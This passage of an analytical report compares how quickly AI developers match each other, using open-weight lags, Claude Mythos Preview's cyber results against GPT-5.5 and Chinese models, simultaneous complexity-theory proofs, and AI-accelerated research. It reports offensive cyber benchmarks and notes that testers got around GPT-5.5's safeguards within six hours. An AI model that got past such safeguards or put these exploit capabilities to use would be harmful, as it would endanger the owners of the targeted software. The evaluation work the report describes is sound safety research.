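| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| Epoch AI, Chinese models | Chinese models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |

The first two figures (Epoch AI rounds the earlier one to three months) are too close to show that the lag grew. The third is longer partly because it covers different models. Llama 3.1-405B, an American model, narrowed the open-weight lag in 2024, but no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release.

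The methods differ too. The October 2025 study averaged over capability levels and could include only those that open-weight models had already reached, so it left out the newest and possibly slowest cases. The Chinese study averaged over days, which gives more weight to a long wait for one new model.

Cloutier and colleagues argue that followers are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open models take to match an era's first leading model halves with each era. For the latest era, which began in late 2025, they give 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Only the 4.8 months is close to half of the eight and a half months it took to match o1, and GPT-5.2 was the stronger model on their tests. Three eras are also very few to base a trend on.

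### Why the true lags are probably longer

Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks more easily than to private ones, by training on similar tasks or by letting the questions slip into the training data. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers push harder for high public scores. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4, an open-weight model from April 2026, on nine benchmarks, two of them private, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists other specialised results from autumn 2026, with lags of about seven months on furniture-assembly problems and six to seven months in cyber skills.

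Release dates can also make the gap between projects look smaller than it is. Z.ai released GLM-5 on 11 February 2026, six days after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Fast Company Middle East reported that many people on social media called it a cut-price Opus. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5 scored 146.6 and Opus 4.6 scored 155.3. OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scored 147.3.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was a closer match in summer 2026. scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 came out 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5 and that its benchmark results, taken at face value, put it at the American frontier. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 outscored Fable 5 on their tests, but they still preferred Fable for daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better tools and largely to the gap between benchmarks and real work.

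All of these figures also leave out unreleased models. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in July, while a follower finishes an equal one in November and releases it at once. The release dates are four months apart, but the follower finished ten months later. Leading companies may also never release their best models, for safety or competitive reasons.

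Followers can also delay releasing their models, as the rumour about Anthropic's early reasoning model suggests, and that would make the measured lag longer than the real one. The published figures are lower bounds only if leaders delay longer than followers do. That seems likely when the followers are open-weight developers, which have less reason to hide a model they intend to give away, but nobody has measured it.

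Ho thinks the lag has stayed fairly steady because the difference in computing power between American and Chinese developers has not changed much. He thinks it may now widen, because American companies are building far larger data centres while export controls limit China's supply of chips. Leading developers may also gain more from using AI in their own research. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be growing.

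## Claude Mythos Preview and its rivals

Estimates of the size of the o1 jump were made afterwards and rely mostly on scores the companies reported themselves. Government testers measured the next case as it happened. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had been tracking how well AI models find and exploit software security flaws since 2023. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and by the end of the month AISI had tested both it and its closest rival.

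Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. It gave access to about 40 organisations, including the 12 members of Project Glasswing, which use the model to find flaws in important software before attackers do. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic estimated that another company would release a model with similar cyber skills in six to 18 months.

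### How far ahead of the trend it was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measures the jump with a cyber version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, built from about fifteen benchmarks. Some are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a small test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Others use simulated company networks or known flaws in real software.

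Few models have taken every test, so a plain average would mislead. The general index deals with this by estimating a skill level for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark at the same time. In its basic form, which Epoch AI modified for the cyber version, the formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (skill − difficulty)))

Here s is how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Near the top of a benchmark, a large difference in skill barely changes the scores. If s is 1, a model one unit of skill below the difficulty scores 27 per cent, and a model one unit above it scores 73 per cent. Models two and four units above the difficulty are just as far apart in skill, but they score 88 and 98 per cent.

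Some benchmarks also contain tasks that no model could complete, so Epoch AI lowers the maximum score. ExploitGym tests models on 898 flaws but estimates that only 60 to 70 per cent of them allow the required result. Epoch AI treats 65 per cent as full marks, so a model that succeeds on 292 flaws gets 50 per cent instead of 33.

Epoch AI then compares each model with a straight-line trend that starts in early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. The intervals overlap, but the central estimate for Anthropic's model is about four months higher.

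This jump was mainly in exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI is less sure that there was a similar jump in finding new flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations exceeded their 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly already checked it with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

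### GPT-5.5 three weeks later

AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April. On its expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, as the technology news site The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The difference is within the margin of error. In AISI's first test of Mythos Preview, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model had succeeded 73 per cent of the time. Both models scored far higher than their makers' other recent models, with GPT-5.4 at 52.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6 per cent.

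AISI also tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten runs. GPT-5.5 later completed it in two of ten. The simulation has no active defenders, so these results don't show that either model could break into a well-protected company.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was not a one-off, and thinks cyber skill is emerging as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and programming. The timing supports this. OpenAI could hardly have built GPT-5.5 in response to a model announced a few weeks earlier, so it must already have had most of the capability. If cyber skill comes with general ability, projects at the same general level will tend to gain it at about the same time, and even a steep jump will not put one far ahead.

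### The later checkpoint

The version of Mythos Preview in that comparison was an early checkpoint, meaning a copy of the model saved partway through its development. AISI then received a newer one and reported the results in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| AISI test | Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
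| Company network attack, runs completed | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Industrial control system attack, runs completed | 0 | 0 | 3 of 10 |

Anthropic's partners had been using the newer checkpoint since 7 April, so GPT-5.5 had matched a weaker model than the one they already had.

Ten runs per model is a small sample. If two equally good models completed nine of twenty runs between them, there would be more than a one-in-three chance of a split at least as uneven as six to three. The industrial simulation is somewhat better evidence, because no other model had completed it.

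Several of the other tests were too easy to separate the two models. AISI has six tasks that it estimates would take an expert more than eight hours. Under AISI's usual compute limit, Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and completed the sixth every time once AISI lifted the limit.

*New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, in The Decoder, describes a similar ceiling in the security company XBOW's own tests. Mythos Preview found 92 per cent of the flaws and GPT-5.5 found 88 per cent. The gap looks wider when expressed as flaws found for each one missed, which is about 11 for Mythos Preview and 7.5 for GPT-5.5.

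Epoch AI could measure a larger difference in June because harder benchmarks had come out by then. Much of Mythos Preview's advantage on the index comes from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, where scores were further from the maximum, along with AISI's simulated networks and one of Anthropic's own benchmarks. OpenAI caught up with the early checkpoint on the older tests within about three weeks, but in June it was still behind the newer checkpoint on the harder tests.

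The gap also depends on how much each user spends. XBOW found that a GPT-5.5 agent given more time often matched or beat Mythos Preview at a lower cost. A security team with a fixed budget might not have noticed that Anthropic was ahead.

### When rivals drew level

Epoch AI estimates that the old trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level in early November 2026, seven months after the announcement. If OpenAI stayed three months ahead of the trend, as it was with GPT-5.5, it would have reached that level in early August, giving Anthropic a lead of about four months. The estimates have wide intervals, so the lead could have been much shorter or longer.

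The later test results fit that estimate fairly well. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by 23 July, four publicly released closed models had completed the company network attack, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten. Those two were probably Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest American models in a comparison that the Chinese developer Z.ai published in August. If so, OpenAI had matched the newer Mythos checkpoint on this test within three and a half months.

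By contrast, Claude Mythos had a large lead when the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models on finding flaws and carrying out attacks. It scored 80, compared with 49 for Grok-4.5 and 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol. *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026), a Chinese trade report on the results from CBINEWS, says Booz Allen expected most of the other models to reach the same level within six months. Safeguards on public models can lower their scores, and the British and American institutes switched these off for their tests. If Booz Allen left them on, that could explain some of the disagreement.

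Booz Allen also found that Claude Sonnet, a much weaker model, performed about as well as Mythos when testers connected Sonnet to software that coordinates its work. Rivals may therefore be able to close part of a gap between models without training a better model.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight developers were further behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by AISI in July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in most of 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on separate tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. CAISI also rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills as similar to those of Opus 4.6.

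The capability gap can grow even as the lag shrinks. AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. A follower eight months behind can complete tasks half as long as the leader's at the first rate, while a follower five and a half months behind can complete tasks only about 44 per cent as long at the second. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* makes the same observation about Chinese models in general, which it says are fewer months behind, though each month now brings more progress.

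AISI warned that its figure does not predict whether open-weight models will replicate the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 had matched models from before the jump. If open-weight developers can copy the jump in four to seven months, they should reach Mythos Preview's level between August and November 2026. If they instead follow the old trend four to seven months behind, they should reach it between March and June 2027.

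The first evidence came from Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July. It completed the company network attack in one of ten runs and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 22 for the early Mythos checkpoint. On ExploitBench it scored 32 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76. It never reached the benchmark's most serious level, full control of the target program, which the American models reached on about half of the 41 tasks. The security firm Irregular was more impressed. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that Kimi K3 could solve some of Irregular's test of long attacks, on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025.

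Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four weeks later, and people disagree about whether it matched Mythos Preview. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold "by all measures". It did match Mythos Preview on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, scoring 84.5 per cent according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, compared with 83 for Mythos Preview in *Section 3* of Anthropic's report on that model. But Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially at its ceiling. On ExploitBench, Z.ai's own figures are 54.4 for GLM-5.3, 76.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 78.0 for Fable 5.

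Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index, but only level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that means January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The harder tests support Barry's reading over Lambert's. Still, GLM-5.3 is a capable attacker. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in a controlled test it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

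| Standard | Model that met it | Days after 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint's score on AISI's expert tasks | GPT-5.5 | 23 or fewer |
| Newer checkpoint's six completed network attacks in ten | Probably GPT-5.6 Sol | 107 or fewer |
| At least one completed network attack, open-weight | Kimi K3 | 100 |
| Mythos Preview's CyberGym score, open-weight | GLM-5.3 | 129 |
| Mythos Preview's level on Epoch AI's cyber index, open-weight | Not GLM-5.3 | More than 129 |

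### What restricted release changed

Because Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, competitors could not train on its outputs, but they still learned from the announcement that such a model was possible.

The restriction can't have slowed OpenAI much, since its own model was almost ready. It also became less effective once OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale, with safeguards meant to block harmful requests. AISI took six hours to find a way around them that worked on every malicious cyber request it tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not confirm that the final version worked.

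The restriction may have mattered more for Chinese developers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of their apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to improve Kimi K3. Kimi K3 matched leading models on general tests but fell far short on ExploitBench, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the difference. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn plenty about programming and general subjects but little about exploits.

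That pattern is suggestive, but it has other explanations. Moonshot may have put less effort into cyber skills. Kimi K3 also came out so soon after Fable 5 that there was little time for large-scale distillation.

GLM-5.3 shows that a follower can make fast progress even on skills American companies try to withhold. Z.ai kept GLM-5.2's base model and changed only the later training, yet the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 in about two months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, a method that, like DeepSeek's recipe for R1, does not need a rival's answers. Z.ai's model card says that cyber skill developed faster than the company had expected, which somewhat supports AISI's view that this skill is partly a by-product.

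Z.ai restricted its own model much more briefly. It gave selected security partners early access and held back the weights for two weeks of testing, then released them for anyone to download. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their most cyber-capable models.

It is too early to say whether restricting Mythos Preview delayed rivals in matching it. In 2025, open-weight developers took six to ten months to match the cyber skills of models on general sale. If matching Mythos Preview takes well over ten months, that would suggest the restriction slowed rivals, although a large jump might take longer to match anyway.

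Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing of attacks for Project Glasswing, said the company's partners found many thousands of serious flaws within weeks, in some cases twice as many as they would normally find in a year. He also expected Mythos to "look quite dumb" compared with newer models within a year.

Lambert doubts that the delay was essential. In early autumn he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had released the weights in April, because GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and little had changed. After a wave of critical flaws in widely used software in October, he largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it. His argument depends on GLM-5.3 being as capable as Mythos Preview, but GLM-5.3 scored lower on Epoch AI's index.

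## The same mathematical proofs from two companies in autumn 2026

Comparing Claude Mythos Preview with its rivals meant comparing test scores, which have margins of error and ceilings. Theorems are easier to compare, since a company has either proved one or it hasn't. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both settled two famous problems in theoretical computer science, publishing on the same day each time. The argument for a single leader assumes that one project makes a jump in capability first, but here two projects seem to have made it at the same time.

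### The two problems

The 3-SAT problem is to determine whether n yes-or-no variables can be set so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition offers three ways to satisfy it, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Checking every choice of values takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. In August 2026 the best known method took about 1.307ⁿ steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in a public list of open problems. For 100 variables that is roughly 400 billion steps.

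The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, puts a limit on this kind of progress. Researchers might lower 1.307 further, but there is supposed to be some number above 1 that they can never get below. OpenAI's algorithm breaks every such limit. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch, gives its running time. Leaving out constant factors, it is roughly:

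2^(n × log log n / √log n)

The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for large enough n the algorithm beats any fixed number above 1. But when n is 2²⁵⁶ the fraction is still 0.5, which is worse than the old record's equivalent of 0.39. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any input a computer could hold. The algorithm's importance is theoretical, because many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis.

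The other problem compares two formulas for a square grid of numbers. If the rows are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger grids, both formulas combine one product for every way of picking one entry from each row and column, so a 20-by-20 grid has more than two quintillion products. There are shortcuts for computing the determinant in far fewer steps, but in the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that there are none for the permanent. His conjecture is that two classes of formulas, VP and VNP, differ. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that VP contains the families of formulas that a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications can compute, and that VNP is a broader class that includes the permanent.

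The answers were surprising for different reasons. Many theorists had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove its stronger version any time soon. Both have now been disproved. Theorists mostly expected VP ≠ VNP to be true but had no way to prove it. In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, 张 (2026) reports that Tom Gur of Cambridge University thinks the work went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had.

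### Who knew what, and when

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | | Reports a failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis |
| 8 September | Announces a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem | |
| 23 September | Date on its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture | |
| 5 October | | Its model's 3SUM result appears |
| 6 October | Releases solutions to 372 problems, including Unique Games | |
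| 16 October | | Internal model finds the core algorithm against the Exponential Time Hypothesis |
| 25 October | Date on its refutation of the hypothesis | |
| 26 October | Releases the refutation | Releases its own refutation |
| 20 November | | News of a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis |
| 23 November | Releases a proof of VP ≠ VNP | Releases a proof of VP ≠ VNP about four hours earlier |

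The 16 October date comes from Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which credits the discovery to an internal Claude model working without human input. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) dates both companies' announcements to 26 October. Anthropic's paper went online at 05:12 UTC on 27 October, when it was still the evening of the 26th in California.

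Anthropic therefore had its main idea ten days before OpenAI announced anything. It is less clear when OpenAI's model found its algorithm. The date on a manuscript shows roughly when the company finished writing, and OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is dated 13 days before its release. But the refutation was not in the huge release of 6 October, which included OpenAI's other big results in complexity theory. Assuming OpenAI would have included the refutation if it had been ready, its model probably found the algorithm between about 6 and 25 October, and neither company was more than about ten days ahead. However, OpenAI could have held the result back for more checking.

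Outsiders could not see how close the two companies were. On 21 October, in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow guessed that Claude was perhaps not as good at proving theorems as OpenAI's unreleased model. He was judging Claude by a model he could use, but Anthropic also had an unreleased model, which had found its algorithm five days earlier.

The dates for VP ≠ VNP are release dates, and proofs released within hours of each other could have been found weeks apart. A company with a finished proof has every reason to publish as soon as a rival does, because a week later its proof would look like a copy. Anthropic released its algorithm on the same day that OpenAI released its own, but had found it ten days earlier.

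### How alike the proofs are

Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist who has written a long survey of such problems, found the techniques in the VP ≠ VNP papers similar on a first reading (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). He says both proofs start with some kind of compression and finish with diagonalization, an old method that constructs an object to differ from every entry on a list. Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, the programme that mathematicians had built specifically to separate the permanent from the determinant. Both models departed from this established approach in a similar way, which suggests a common source of some kind.

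The two results differ, though. Leaving out constant factors, Anthropic proved that computing the permanent of an n-by-n grid takes at least n^((log n)^(1/3)) steps, and OpenAI proved that it takes at least n^((log n)^(1/4)). If log n is 4,096, these bounds are n¹⁶ and n⁸. Both grow faster than any fixed power of n, so both prove the conjecture, but Anthropic's is stronger. 张 also reports that the proofs differ at some key steps. It is hard to see why OpenAI would have come out with a weaker theorem if it had copied Anthropic's paper in four hours, though it could still have had an earlier hint.

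Both refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis use an algorithm that counts all the solutions to a 3-SAT problem, although refuting the hypothesis only requires finding out whether there is one. This could mean that the models used related methods, but the evidence is weak because many algebraic methods count solutions as a by-product.

### Results that only one company announced

OpenAI's biggest solo result in complexity theory was its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an answer even slightly better than the standard approximation is as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Gasarch (2026) recalls in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that in January he expected the proof to take another 10 to 20 years. His forecasts were not reliable, since in 2006 he had expected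 it by 2011. But the proof doesn't look like a small step. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years and described the proof's central construction as "some alien craziness".

Anthropic's 3SUM result concerns a simpler question: whether any three numbers in a list of n whole numbers add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps, and *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that people widely believed no method could have an exponent below 2. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes that belief by lowering the exponent to 1.9992, although for a billion numbers this saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, ignoring constant factors. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, and the two researchers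 simplified and strengthened it.

Two equally capable companies should each produce plenty of results that the other lacks, so such results don't show that OpenAI was ahead on one kind of problem and Anthropic on another. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, notes that OpenAI's AI solved under 10 per cent of the problems it received, which implies that OpenAI gave it more than 3,700. If two equally good systems each tried the same 1,000 problems and solved a random 10 per cent, they would both solve about ten of them, and each would solve about 90 that the other didn't. In practice the overlap would be larger because some problems are easier than others for everyone, but smaller if the companies chose different problems.

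A solo result is evidence of a lead only if the other company tried the same problem and failed. Matrix multiplication comes close to such a case. The time needed to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers grows as a power of n, and researchers try to lower the exponent. The best known exponent was about 2.3755 in 1990. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind lowered it to 2.37117 in August 2026 and that OpenAI reached 2.25 in October, at first only for complex numbers. At the pace of the previous 36 years, OpenAI's step would have taken about 1,000 years. As with the atomic bomb, the figure is so large partly because earlier progress was so slow. Still, both companies had worked on the same problem and OpenAI did far better, although DeepMind's result was two months old by then.

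By August, a member of Anthropic's staff had asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Claude failed, but it raised the share of the function's zeros (the points where it equals zero) known to obey the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). A little over three months later, on 20 November, Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic models to prove a more general version. A rival's failure on a problem in autumn 2026 may therefore be weak evidence of what it could do by winter.

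OpenAI had its own famous solo result in September, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, Gasarch (2026) writes that he and Fortnow had agreed a week earlier that an AI solution to a comparable problem might be a long way off.

### Simultaneous discovery before AI

People have often made the same discovery at about the same time. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 discoveries and inventions made independently by two or more people, including calculus, oxygen and natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention depends on the existing stock of knowledge as well as on mental ability. Once the necessary parts exist and enough capable people are working with them, somebody will combine them, and often several people will.

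The sociologist Robert Merton took this further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries, most of them by two people. Merton thought that discoveries by a single person would often have been multiples if others hadn't abandoned the same work when they saw that someone had published. This could easily have happened in autumn 2026, because Anthropic had little reason to finish if its model was only halfway to proving the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October.

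In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that chance could explain much of Merton's pattern. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples at random. Many apples would have one hand on them, but some would have two or more.

| People making the same discovery | Merton's count | Expected from Price's apples |
|---|---|---|
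| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 4 |

Price's model fits well for discoveries made by two, three or four people. It predicts too few by five or more, perhaps because some problems are more visible or readier to be solved than others and so attract more people. Although everyone in the model is equally able, 368 apples are grabbed by exactly one person, twice as many as are grabbed by two.

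Critics objected that many of the listed cases did not involve the same discovery. Thomas Kuhn (1959) had examined twelve men associated with the conservation of energy and found that hardly any two had said the same thing. Their ideas looked alike mainly to later readers who knew the finished theory. The economist Jacob Schmookler (1966) complained that such lists confuse a general type of invention with a specific one. Two people who each built "a steamboat" may have built quite different machines.

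This criticism applies less to the proofs of 2026. Both companies proved the same statement about the permanent, and both expressed their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Their methods and bounds differ, as Kuhn would have expected, but proving the same statement by a different method still counts as replication.

### Why two laboratories might arrive together

Shared knowledge explains simultaneous discoveries by AI companies even better than it explains those by scientists in the past. OpenAI and Anthropic build similar language models, use similar chips, hire from the same small pool of researchers and train on largely the same published mathematics. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP combines diagonalization with a variant of a tool by Volker Strassen, both already published. If two models improve at a similar pace, they will become able to solve a given problem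 at around the same time. The near-simultaneous cyber results of April also fit this pattern.

The companies also know which problems are famous. Aaronson wrote in November that a proof of P ≠ NP, the best-known open question in the field, was now on everybody's mind, "*certainly*" at the AI companies. Companies that try the same problems will solve some of them at about the same time, so the matches are less surprising than if two companies had picked the same obscure problem.

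Common causes like this weaken the premise that one project gets the jump first. If a jump comes from an insight that only one team has, that team may well be the only one to make it. But general progress in models tends to be shared, except by projects with less computing power or a weaker starting model.

### Telling independent arrival from a leak or a hint

News reports such as *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) called the results independent. They may well be, but the coincidence alone can't show it, because rumours about unreleased results circulate. In *Every call* (2026), an exasperated comic dialogue, Aaronson says that many earlier rumours of mathematical breakthroughs at the companies proved correct, and that he has specific information about a code-breaking result they haven't yet released. If he can learn of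 such a result, so can people at a rival company.

A hint can be useful even if it contains no mathematics. The fact that an atomic bomb could work was itself a valuable secret. A company trying thousands of problems can give each one only a small share of its computing time, but if it hears that one has been solved, it can put all of that time into that problem.

The hint would have helped much more with the Exponential Time Hypothesis than with VP ≠ VNP. Most theorists believed the hypothesis, which is false, so a rumour that it was false would have redirected a model that was trying to prove it. The truth of VP ≠ VNP was never in doubt, so a rumour could have revealed only that a proof was within reach. The dates are also better documented for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic's date of 16 October rules out a hint from OpenAI's announcement, though not a private leak before it.

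Several kinds of evidence could settle the question, most directly time-stamped logs of when each company set its model on the problem, what instructions it gave and when the main idea appeared. A company could show when it had found a proof, without revealing the proof at the time, by publishing a digital fingerprint of it immediately and the proof itself later. A sudden rise in the computing time a company spent on one problem, just after a rival solved it, would suggest that the company had received a hint.

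The proofs themselves could also contain evidence of a leak. Shared ideas would be weak evidence, because there may be only one sensible way to prove the theorem, but the same odd notation, unnecessary step or mistake in both proofs would be much stronger. Researchers could also ask a model trained before October 2026 to settle the hypothesis many times, telling it in half of the runs that the hypothesis is false. If it succeeded only in those runs, a hint would have made a real difference. If it succeeded about equally often with and without the hint, the companies would hardly have needed one.

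### Why matching proofs need not mean equal models

Even a truly independent match shows only that both companies' models can find the proofs, and one may find them far more easily than the other. Suppose one model has a 10 per cent chance of finding a proof on each attempt, and another has a 0.1 per cent chance. With 30 attempts, the first will succeed at least once about 96 per cent of the time. With 3,000 attempts, the second will do so about 95 per cent of the time. Their published proofs could be equally good, even though the first model is a hundred times as likely to succeed on each attempt and would be far more useful in everyday work.

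Comparing the models requires knowing how many attempts each made, how much computing time each used and how often each failed. The stronger bound on VP ≠ VNP favours Anthropic's model, but a single theorem is weak evidence of general ability.

Publication also narrows whatever gap there was. By 28 October, two days after the announcements, two mathematicians had posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Some of the underlying ability was also already on sale. On 23 November, the day of the two VP ≠ VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved another problem that had been open for decades. They posted a method that finds the shortest network connecting a set of points and runs in time proportional to the size of the input. They credited the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which any customer could use.

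## AI that speeds up its own maker's research

GPT-6.2 Astra helped three outside researchers with a problem in computer science. Companies that build such models also use them for AI research, and can use versions nobody else has. If a better model helps its maker finish the next one sooner, the company's progress could speed up steadily without any jump. Its lead might then grow if its rivals did not also speed up.

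### How AI research could feed on itself

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine this feedback in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine AI systems that can replace any AI researcher who works remotely, and ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the supply of chips stayed fixed. All the gains would have to come from software, in which they include a model's design, training method and data. They point out that this acceleration wouldn't require a discontinuous jump, since ordinary improvements would feed back into research.

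A company with AI systems that can do research could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so its progress would speed up a great deal. Whether it kept speeding up would depend on how quickly research got harder. Better software would make the automated researchers more productive, but they would find the easiest improvements first, and later ones would be harder to find.

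Suppose that software twice as good does research twice as fast, and let r be the number of times software doubles whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so doublings come faster only if r is above 1. If r is 2, the factor is about 0.71, so if the first doubling takes six months, the next takes just over four and the one after that takes three. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

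Eth and Davidson think r is probably above 1, because AI software seems to have improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. In the evidence they cite, the time for training to become twice as efficient ranges from 25 days for the video game Dota to 16 months for image recognition. For language models, one analysis gives about eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of five to 14. An informal analysis finds that the cost of running a language model of a given ability halved every 3.6 months. They settle on a doubling time of about six months. They measure research effort by the number of human researchers, which may overstate r because those researchers also had more computing power each year.

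Two obstacles could slow an AI company that uses its own AI to speed up research. A fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments the company can run at once, and training each new model could take months. One reply is that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster.

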